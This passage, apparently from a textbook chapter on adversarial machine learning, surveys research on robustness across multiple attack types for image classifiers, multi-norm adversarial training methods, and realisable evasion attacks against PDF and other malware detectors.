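*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robustness to the attack used in training predicts robustness to others. If it did, developers could keep improving the usual score and expect wider protection. The study covered 706 networks, 187 of them from published work. Most had been trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, or against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet.

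The evaluation used six unforeseen attacks. Two were norm-bounded, one with a larger budget in the norm used for training and one in a different norm. ReColor shifts the image's colours, and StAdv warps the image. PPGD and LPA limit how much the altered image can differ from the original, as measured by another network's internal features.

For each attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts networks' robustness to that attack from their robustness to the trained attack. R², the share of the variation between networks that the line explains, was above 0.7 for every norm-bounded attack in every setting, but close to zero for LPA and StAdv among the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The line predicted robustness to ReColor well, so robustness to the trained attack can be informative about an attack that is not norm-bounded.

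The fast one-step network of Wong and colleagues, discussed earlier, scored 43.3% against the trained ℓ∞ attack and an average of 24.8% against the six others. The network with the highest score on the trained attack reached 70.7% on that attack and averaged 35.8% on the others, a gain of 27 points on the first measure but 11 on the second. A network that used hypersphere embedding, which rescales internal features and weights to a fixed length, scored only 53.8% on the trained attack but averaged 46.2% on the others.

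Hypersphere embedding exceeded the fitted line by 16 points, and the margin method MMA exceeded it by 11. Variation regularisation, which was designed for unforeseen attacks, also did better than the line predicted. But Li and colleagues ran the four attacks without norm limits for a fixed number of gradient steps. A defence that interferes with gradients could score well on such tests without being robust, as MMA's weaker results under AutoAttack suggest.

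Li and colleagues extend the fitted lines to estimate that an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network perfectly robust to the attack it was trained on would average only 52% against the six others. The best network in their ranking is about 30 points short of perfect, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing well beyond the data.

When the attack changed, accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks and 42 points for ℓ2-trained ones. Much of the larger loss may come from stronger attacks, so it does not show that ℓ2 training is worse preparation. The ℓ2 networks trained with a budget of 0.5, and one test used an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, that attack allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the trained budget. The other norm-bounded test doubled the ℓ2 budget to 1.

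Two networks with similar scores against one type of attack can also differ widely against another, even when the scores correlate strongly across hundreds of networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and tested them under AutoAttack, with budgets of 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. They varied each network's first layers, called the stem. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each in one step, whereas a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually, using small overlapping filters. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the same basic training.

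| Network | First layers | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 60.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 62.1 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 |

Replacing ConvNeXt-T's patch stem with a convolutional one raised accuracy by half a point under the trained ℓ∞ attack, 11 points under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ1. A change that improves accuracy under the trained attack can also reduce it under others. When Singh and colleagues started from a well-trained ordinary network and then added heavy augmentation of the training images, the augmentation raised the patch version's ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1%. The convolutional version improved under all three attacks. Accuracy under the trained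 attack is a useful guide when networks differ widely in overall quality, but a poor way to choose between networks of similar quality.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

These experiments show that protection often fails to carry over to other types of attack, but not whether better training could fix this. A small example shows how the data themselves can prevent protection from carrying over.

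Suppose every positive input has one strong feature equal to 1 and a hundred weak features equal to 0.1, and every negative input has the signs reversed. A classifier can use the strong feature alone or add up the weak ones, and it labels an input as positive if the resulting score is above zero. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, while the changes an ℓ1 attacker makes can add up to at most 2 across all features. The table shows the score of a positive input.

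| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.2 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Sum of the weak features | 10 | −10 | 8 |

Each rule withstands one attacker and fails completely against the other, just as concentrated and spread-out weights protected linear filters against different norms.

No classification rule can resist both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower each weak feature of a positive input from 0.1 to −0.1, and the ℓ1 attacker can raise the strong feature of a negative input from −1 to 1. Both attacks produce the same input, with a strong feature of 1 and a hundred weak features of −0.1, so whichever label the classifier gives it, one of the attacks succeeds.

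The conflict depends on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by only 0.15, the two attacks no longer meet, and a classifier can combine the features. The rule

8 × strong feature + sum of weak features

gives a positive input a score of 18 before any attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower it to 1.8 and the ℓ1 attacker to 2, so the rule withstands both.

### The theorem for ℓ∞ and ℓ1

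Tramèr and Boneh prove a version of this conflict for noisy data. They call two types of attack mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two. Their data come from a model with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1:

- the strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise;
- the weak features x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

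A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sum of the weak features can be very informative. With α = 2 and d = 400, each weak feature has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label. Their sum has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

The theorem concerns an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2. With error rates as the measure of risk, every classifier f satisfies:

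½ [R(f, ℓ∞) + R(f, ℓ1)] ≥ ½

A classifier that gives every input the same label achieves exactly ½, so no classifier beats it on this average.

The proof uses the collision in the example above. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, which gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class. The ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature. Suppose the classifier labels as positive a share p of the inputs that combine a strong feature from the positive class with weak features from the negative class. The ℓ∞ attacker produces these inputs from positive examples, so the classifier is right on them with probability p, while the ℓ1 attacker produces them from negative examples, so the classifier is right with probability 1 − p. The same argument applies to the opposite mixture. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1, and stronger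 attacks of the same two types can only reduce that total.

A classifier can easily withstand either attack alone. With α = 2, d = 400 and p₀ = 97.7%, the strong feature gives 97.7% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, whose budget is 0.2. The sum of the weak features gives about 97% under the ℓ1 attack, which can change the sum by at most 2. No single classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of dual norms, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ3, but it does not apply to ℓ2, which is its own dual.

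They also show that different budgets can remove the conflict. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, an ℓ1 budget of 3, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy even if the attacker can choose either attack for each input. It uses the strong feature's sign but not its magnitude, so the ℓ1 attacker gains nothing by pushing that feature far past zero. No linear classifier can do better than guessing against the same choice of attacks.

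### The theorem for ℓ∞ and rotation

The second theorem replaces the ℓ1 attacker with one who slightly rotates or shifts an image. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary around y with variance 1/α². All the weak features have the same distribution, so rearranging them neither adds nor removes information. The attacker can therefore gain only by moving the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

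A classifier can resist this by ignoring all N positions and relying on the weak features elsewhere, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse those. A classifier that instead relies on the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails once the feature moves. For an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, every classifier satisfies:

½ [R(f, ℓ∞) + R(f, rotation and shift)] ≥ ½ − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the number of positions N grows, so the two types are nearly mutually exclusive for large N.

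The difficult step is showing that moving features can make the strong feature appear to have the opposite sign. Weak features vary so much that some look like a strong feature from the other class. With α = 2 and d = 200, about six of the 48 weak features within reach of a positive example fall below −1. The attacker can swap one of these into the strong feature's usual place and hide the real strong feature among the weak ones.

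The proof has two stages. First, moving the strong feature to a random position among N gives almost the same distribution as having weak features in all N positions, whichever class the strong feature came from. The difference is of order 1/√N. Second, the attacker can therefore hide a positive strong feature, then reverse the procedure as if a negative one had been hidden. The result looks almost exactly like an example with a negative strong feature and positive weak ones, and the ℓ∞ attacker can produce the same mixture from a negative example. The rest of the argument is the same as for ℓ1.

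Tramèr and Boneh estimate the limit numerically for α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack and another does under rotation and shifting, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

### From the model to photographs

The theorems show that a conflict between robustness to different types of attack can come from the data. If photographs had this structure, a larger network or a better search during training would not remove the conflict. The theorems also suggest looking for useful information that one attacker can erase with a small perturbation and another cannot. In ImageNet-UA, ℓ2 robustness fell as strong ℓ∞ training raised ℓ∞ robustness. This would be expected if networks were moving from many weak features to a few strong ones, but it does not prove that they were.

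The theorems also do not show that real images contain such a conflict at the budgets used in experiments. The proof needs two attacks that turn examples of different classes into the same input, or nearly the same input. For photographs, that would usually mean an image that could be produced either by adding faint noise to a photo of a cat or by slightly rotating a photo of a dog. People can usually recognise an object despite faint noise or a small rotation, which suggests that enough information survives both. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that successful attacks are inevitable. They hypothesise that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties of these distributions.

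Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this more limited reading. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 and 53.4% under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ network therefore did not fail because of an unavoidable conflict, since another network of the same design withstood both attacks on many images. The ℓ∞ network also scored only about 9% under the worst small rotation or shift, barely better than the 5.9% of an undefended network, and a network trained on rotations scored zero under ℓ∞ attacks. But networks trained against both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations classified well over half the images correctly under either, so the two kinds of robustness are not mutually exclusive on these photographs.

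## Training against several types of attack at once

A defender who expects several types of attack can include all of them in training. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. Both run a separate attack of each type, A₁ to Aₙ, on every training image. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attacked copy has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

max: Σᵢ [ max over k of loss(f(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

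avg: Σᵢ (1/n) Σₖ loss(f(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

If an ℓ∞ attack raises an image's loss to 0.2 and a rotation raises it to 2, "max" trains only on the rotated copy, while "avg" trains on both copies and uses their average loss, 1.1. The computation needed for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

### Two strategies for two risks

Each strategy approximately minimises a different risk. If Sₖ is the perturbation set for type k, the two risks are:

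R_max = R(f, S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

R_avg = (1/n) Σₖ R(f, Sₖ)

R_max is the expected loss against an attacker who picks the most harmful attack type for each input. If the loss counts errors, R_max equals one minus the true union accuracy. R_avg is the expected loss against an attacker who picks a type uniformly at random, so "avg" is expected-loss training with equal prior probabilities.

Tramèr and Boneh tested both strategies on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, and rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives union accuracy in per cent.

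| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ alone | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other type alone | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| "Avg" | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| "Max" | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Ideal | 66.2 | 71.0 |

The ideal assumes that one network could match the specialist for each attack type, and that every image it classifies correctly under the harder attack is also classified correctly under the other. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the ideal is 66.2%, the ℓ1 specialist's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. "Max" training fell about five points short of the ideal for both pairs. It did much better than the ℓ∞ specialist, but beat the ℓ1 specialist by only eight points.

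The difference between "max" and "avg" is small for a test on 1,000 images. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy in training, so their errors came from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks. The errors also overlapped heavily, as the "max" network withstood ℓ∞ attacks on about 98% of the images on which it withstood ℓ1 attacks.

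### Attacks that combine types

An attacker can also combine attack types on a single image. Tramèr and Boneh model this by splitting the budget, giving a share β to the first type and 1 − β to the second. With β = 0.5, an attacker could rotate an image by up to 15° and then add ℓ∞ noise of up to 2/255.

Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one alone. The largest drop in score each attack can cause is proportional to its budget, so a mixture lowers the score by a weighted average of the two drops. For a classifier with weights (2, 1), an ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.5 lowers the score by 1.5, and an ℓ1 attack with budget 1 lowers it by 2. Combining the two attacks at half their budgets lowers it by 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, less than the ℓ1 attack alone.

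Non-linear classifiers have no such guarantee. On Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data, where the weak features have means of ±η, the non-linear classifier from the previous section resists an attacker who must choose between an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3. A mixed attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and a third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to zero. The two classes then look identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

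An attacker can gain by combining rotation with noise, even against linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh prove this on their artificial data for classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. One reason is that half the rotation budget can do much more than half the harm. The attacker looks for a misleading weak feature to put in the strong feature's place, and searching half as many positions finds one almost as misleading. The lowest of 48 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −2.23, and the lowest of 24 about −1.95. The attacker can therefore use half the budget for noise while losing little of the rotation's effect.

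The next table shows how "max" networks performed against both kinds of attacker, in per cent.

| Images and attack types | One type per image | Mixed types |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Tramèr and Boneh describe the mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 as no stronger than the union, although accuracy fell by three points. A small fall is plausible because a network is only approximately linear near an image. Mixing noise with rotation did far more damage, more than doubling the error on MNIST.

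Training on a list of attacks therefore does not protect against their combinations. These tests may understate the problem because they split a budget between attacks, while a real attacker could combine a full rotation with full-strength noise. A defender could add mixtures to the list, but with ten attack types there are already 45 pairs to cover.

Combining attacks could also defeat defences that send each input to a classifier specialised in one type of attack. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a defender could send images with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the ideal average accuracy. But the rotation specialist has zero accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so an attacker could rotate an image slightly to send it to that specialist, then add noise.

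### One search across several norms

"Max" training minimises the union risk only if each separate attack finds the worst change in its own set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* replaces the separate attacks with a single search called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step of the search has three parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
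2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest by that norm's measure, and bring the result back within that norm's budget.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The ℓ∞ candidate changes every pixel slightly, while the ℓ1 candidate changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients. Because the search can switch norms at any step, it can find changes that a search confined to one norm would miss. But it always ends inside one of the sets, so the network is not trained on the full range of mixtures.

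MSD did much better than "max" and "avg" in its first tests, which covered ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. It was also easier to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings tried for "max" gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%. Croce and Hein later compared the methods again on CIFAR-10, with nearly the same budgets, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021). The table gives union accuracy in per cent and, in the last column, the time per pass through the training data in their fine-tuning tests. E-AT is Croce and Hein's own method.

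| Method | MNIST, first tests | CIFAR-10, first tests | CIFAR-10, later tests | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 34.9 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 479 |
| "Max" | 42.1 | 34.9 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 58.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | – | – | 42.4 | 160 |

MSD's 12-point lead over "max" on CIFAR-10 disappeared in later tests. The earlier "max" network was weakest against ℓ1 attacks, at 39.4%, so a poor ℓ1 search during training may have weakened it. MSD's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation, since it calculates one gradient per step and "max" calculates three.

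### Fine-tuning from one norm to several

Croce and Hein reduce the computation further by leaving out ℓ2 attacks. A linear classifier that withstands two norm-bounded attacks also withstands every weighted average of their perturbations, and these averages form a larger set than the union of the two attacks. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, the union contains every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to about 0.22, and the larger set contains every one up to about 0.6. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also resists the ℓ2 attack.

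Neural networks seem to follow the same rule approximately. Croce and Hein trained networks with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets. They chose the pairs so that the predicted ℓ2 protection from mixtures stayed the same while the protection from the union alone varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had similar accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack on each batch of images. In fine-tuning, it chooses each attack with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under that attack:

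probability of ℓ1 = error under ℓ1 / (error under ℓ1 + error under ℓ∞)

A network that already resists ℓ∞ attacks therefore trains mostly on ℓ1 attacks at first. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a large CIFAR-10 network that had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. After three passes through the data, its union accuracy had risen from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy had fallen to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised the union accuracy of one transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%.

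Skipping ℓ2 attacks during training works only if the ℓ2 budget is small enough. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, well above the 0.6 that the rule covers. E-AT, which skips ℓ2 attacks, had a union accuracy of 25.5%, limited entirely by those attacks, while "max" training, which includes them, reached 35.6%.

Training on several norms also gives some protection, though limited, against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight other attacks, including visible patches, snow and elastic warping. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks, was 15.9% for E-AT and 15.3% for "max", compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on one norm.

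### How high union accuracy has risen

Jiang and Singh found that a network fine-tuned on ℓ1 attacks loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one pass through the data. Their method, RAMP, therefore adds a penalty to the "max" loss over the two attacks. For images that the network still labels correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, RAMP penalises differences between the network's predictions for the ℓ1-attacked and ℓ∞-attacked copies.

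With the usual budgets for all three norms, RAMP raised the union accuracy of the large CIFAR-10 network to 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT in the same tests. On ImageNet it reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT on the same transformer, but lost 2.4 points of accuracy both on clean images and under ℓ∞ attacks. These are the highest union accuracies against the three norms of any method described here. The 61.1% that Tramèr and Boneh reported is not comparable, because they used smaller budgets and left out ℓ2 attacks.

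Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from larger networks and extra training data. When Jiang and Singh trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6%, barely more than the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for "max". Each figure varied by about 0.6 points between runs.

A newer method appears to do better only because it defines union accuracy differently. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate copies of a network on different tasks, such as resisting ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. They periodically average the copies' weights and continue training from the average. They report a "union" of 60.68% on CIFAR-10, but this is the mean of 53.29% under ℓ∞ attacks and 68.07% under ℓ2 attacks, and they did not include ℓ1 attacks. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks cannot exceed 53.29%. The method still did well in their own comparison, where MSD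 scored 46.65% under ℓ∞ attacks and 67.12% under ℓ2 attacks with the same network design.

### Adding new attacks over time

All these methods need a list of attacks before training begins, but researchers and attackers keep finding new ones. Retraining from scratch each time is slow, and the deployed classifier stays vulnerable in the meantime. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* therefore allows the classifier to perform less well for a limited period after a new attack appears, but requires it to then return to a higher accuracy against every known attack.

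In its main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network first trained on ℓ2 attacks for 100 passes through the data. It then had ten passes to adapt to each of three new attacks: first StAdv, which warps the image, then ℓ∞ noise, then ReColor, which shifts the image's colours. Some versions trained only on the newest attack, while others also revisited old ones, more often those that currently caused more errors.

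Some versions also had a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores h(x), which it converts into class probabilities:

λ · max of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ over all x′ in the perturbation set

If no attack can change the classifier's scores much, the losses under different attacks stay close together, so training it to resist a new attack should do less to weaken its resistance to earlier ones. The table gives union accuracy, in per cent, over the attacks known at each stage.

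| Training at each update | ℓ2 | + StAdv | + ℓ∞ | + ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 69.7 | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 |
| Old and new attacks | 69.7 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Old and new attacks, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| "Max" over all known attacks | 69.7 | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 |

Some decline is inevitable as more attacks are added, but training only on the newest attack almost erased the earlier protection. Accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% when the network adapted to ℓ∞ attacks, and to 3.9% after ReColor. The penalty slowed this forgetting but did not prevent it, so the network still had to train on old attacks again.

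Training from scratch on all four attacks with "max" gave a union accuracy of 37.4% and took 61 hours. The penalised version that revisited old attacks reached 34.9% in 27 hours, including the initial training. But fine-tuning with "max" and no penalty also took about 27 hours in total and scored slightly higher, at 36.0%. The penalised version's practical advantage is faster updates, because it runs one attack on each batch of images while "max" runs every known attack. It adapted to ReColor in 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 hours for "max". A deployed classifier would have stayed exposed during that time. The penalty accounted for about one of the 3.4 hours.

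The penalty also improved accuracy against attacks not yet used in training. After training only on ℓ2 attacks, the penalised network had 48.2% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. The StAdv tests used only 20 optimisation steps, so a stronger search might find more weaknesses. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results than adding them one at a time.

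## Attacks that must work in the real world

An attacker who finds a harmful change to a digital image can use it at once, because a list of altered pixel values is already an image. For a program, a message or network traffic, the attacker also has to make a real one that produces the altered numbers and still does its job. If the threat model leaves out this step, training prepares the classifier partly for attacks that nobody can carry out.

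### Changing numbers and changing files

Write φ(e) for the list of features that a detector computes from a real object e, such as a file. A feature-space attacker starts from x = φ(e) and picks any list in the perturbation set N(x). A realisable attacker turns e into another working object e′, so the lists within this attacker's reach are:

R(e) = { φ(e′) : the attacker can turn e into e′, and e′ keeps its harmful function }

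The containment guarantee would apply if R(e) always lay inside N(x), but usually the two sets only overlap. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Suppose malicious traffic consists of 10 connections of 200 bytes, with features (10, 200, 2,000). Within an ℓ2 budget of 1,000, a feature-space attacker can lower the total to 1,000 without changing the other two features, but no real traffic can have the features (10, 200, 1,000). A real attacker can open ten more connections, which changes the features to (20, 200, 4,000). The ℓ2 distance is then about 2,000, twice the budget.

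Files show the same mismatch between the size of a numerical change and its effect. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that a malware author can insert many instructions that do nothing, a large numerical change that doesn't affect what the program does. Removing one JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF is a tiny numerical change, but it may disable the file.

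Some defences are designed around the changes attackers can make. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attackers can alter almost any feature that a detector reads from an unexecuted file by adding useless content to the file. A detector is monotonic if its maliciousness score never falls when a feature value rises. Such a detector is safe from attackers who can only add content, as long as additions only raise feature values. The paper proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector on a suitable set of features, so the difficulty is finding those features.

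Realisable attacks are also slow. Attackers usually cannot construct a file from a list of features, so they have to alter files and test the results. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, altering one Windows program took 45 seconds on average, while PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter its features. Unrealistic examples that are quick to make would be very useful in training if they prepared a classifier for real attacks.

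### Four detectors of malicious PDF files

Tong and colleagues tested this on four detectors, all SVMs with curved boundaries. SL2013 and Hidost use features of a file's structure, each recording whether the file contains a certain path through its tree of objects, such as one leading to a script that runs when the file is opened. SL2013 has 6,087 of these features, and Hidost, a later version that merges paths with similar meanings, has 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the actual values, and PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

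The main realisable attack was EvadeML, which randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising variants and repeats the process. It needs the detector's scores but no knowledge of how the detector works. It runs the variants in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that they are still malicious.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors with a retraining loop:

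1. Train the detector.
2. Attack malicious training examples, using the current detector.
3. Add the resulting feature lists to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain.
4. Stop when the attack finds nothing new, or after a set number of rounds.

This loop keeps the attacks from earlier rounds and works for any kind of classifier. They ran it once with EvadeML and once with a feature-space attack that minimises

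score(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The attack penalises changes to features instead of limiting how much they can change. It alters one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several points to avoid poor solutions. The table gives the percentage of 100 unseen malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained in feature space |
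|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 (no retraining needed) | 100 |

Retraining on EvadeML protected every detector well against that attack. Feature-space retraining gave the structural detectors only part of that protection, but it fully protected PDFRate-R. On ordinary files, it also made Hidost and PDFRate-R catch noticeably less malware when the defender allowed very few false alarms.

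Tong and colleagues were surprised that PDFRate-B withstood EvadeML without any hardening, even though it uses the same 135 features as the vulnerable PDFRate-R. One possible reason is that an attacker can push a count far beyond its usual range, whereas a feature that records only presence can only switch between present and absent.

### Features that the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues then made the feature-space attacker more realistic by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the file's malicious function. To find them, they deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in the sandbox. If the file was still malicious, the matching feature was not conserved. For the remaining features, they replaced the object with one from a harmless file and tested again. Results sometimes differed between files,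 so they dropped a feature if the files that worked without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one.

Only 8 features were conserved for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Some concern scripts, but others, such as the path to a document's pages, are also common in harmless files. Ordinary feature selection therefore misses many of them. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear SVM to use only eight of SL2013's features, it picked three of the conserved ones. A missing author name, for example, may be a good statistical sign of malware, but an attacker can easily add one.

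Repeating the feature-space retraining with one new rule, that the attacker cannot change conserved features, raised robustness to EvadeML from the original 16% to 87% for SL2013, and from the original 2% to 100% for Hidost. The detectors also did better on ordinary files than after feature-space retraining without this rule.

The formula for linear classifiers suggests why the rule helps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst fall in score becomes

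ε Σ |wⱼ|, over features j that are not conserved

Training can then put weight on conserved features without any penalty. In the earlier example with weights (2, 1) and a score of 3, an attack with ε = 1 lowers the score to 0. If the first feature is conserved, the attack lowers it only to 2. The PDF detectors are not linear, but training probably favours conserved features in them for the same reason. The rule also keeps out misleading training examples, such as a file that the loop still labels as malware after the simulated attacker has deleted the script that does the harm.

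The choice of conserved features affects robustness. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, which an expert might pick first, SL2013's robustness rose to 100% but Hidost's reached only 53%. Conserved features alone also don't make a good detector. A version of SL2013 that used only these features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of malicious files at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones.

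### New attacks on the hardened detectors

Retraining on EvadeML protected detectors well against EvadeML but generalised badly to other attacks. Tong and colleagues tested detectors against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware. Most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML had 0% robustness against it, while those trained in feature space with conserved features had 100%.

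Three further attacks altered real files:

- Mimicry+ makes a malicious PDF resemble the files that the detector considers most harmless. It largely evaded the PDFRate-R detector hardened on EvadeML, but feature-space retraining withstood it.
- Reverse Mimicry inserts malicious code into harmless files. It defeated most detectors hardened on EvadeML. It also exposed a weakness that retraining could not fully repair, because it placed scripts on paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not read.
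- A custom attack disguised the keywords that PDFRate looks for. Robustness fell to 30% for PDFRate-R hardened on EvadeML and to zero for a version of PDFRate-B that used only conserved features. PDFRate-B retrained in feature space with conserved features kept 98%.

The last result is surprising because the attack hid the features that were treated as unchangeable in training. The detector must have learned during retraining to use other evidence as well.

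Training against the feature-space attacker probably generalised better because that attacker explored more kinds of change. EvadeML reuses sequences of edits that have worked before and takes its insertions from a fixed collection of harmless files, so a detector can learn to recognise these patterns. The feature-space attacker can change any feature that is not conserved, and its changes may cover much of what other attackers do. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports a similar result for Android malware. Detectors trained on varied attacks, gathered while a program learned a general strategy for evasion, withstood an unseen attacker better than detectors trained on attacks optimised separately for each file, though with some loss of initial accuracy.

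Tong and colleagues' comparison has several weaknesses. MalGAN, which produced the starkest result, changed lists of features rather than actual PDFs. They count the attack as realisable because adding the corresponding objects to a file is easy, but it is the test that most resembles feature-space training. The amount of training may also have differed, since retraining on EvadeML used only 40 malicious files to save time. The study covers one file format, one method of retraining and one way of penalising changes, and it defines conserved features only for binary features.

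### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic training examples in three other areas, with equal numbers of each.

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, for example changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, replaces characters, producing words such as "pKorly". A spelling checker removed 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's.

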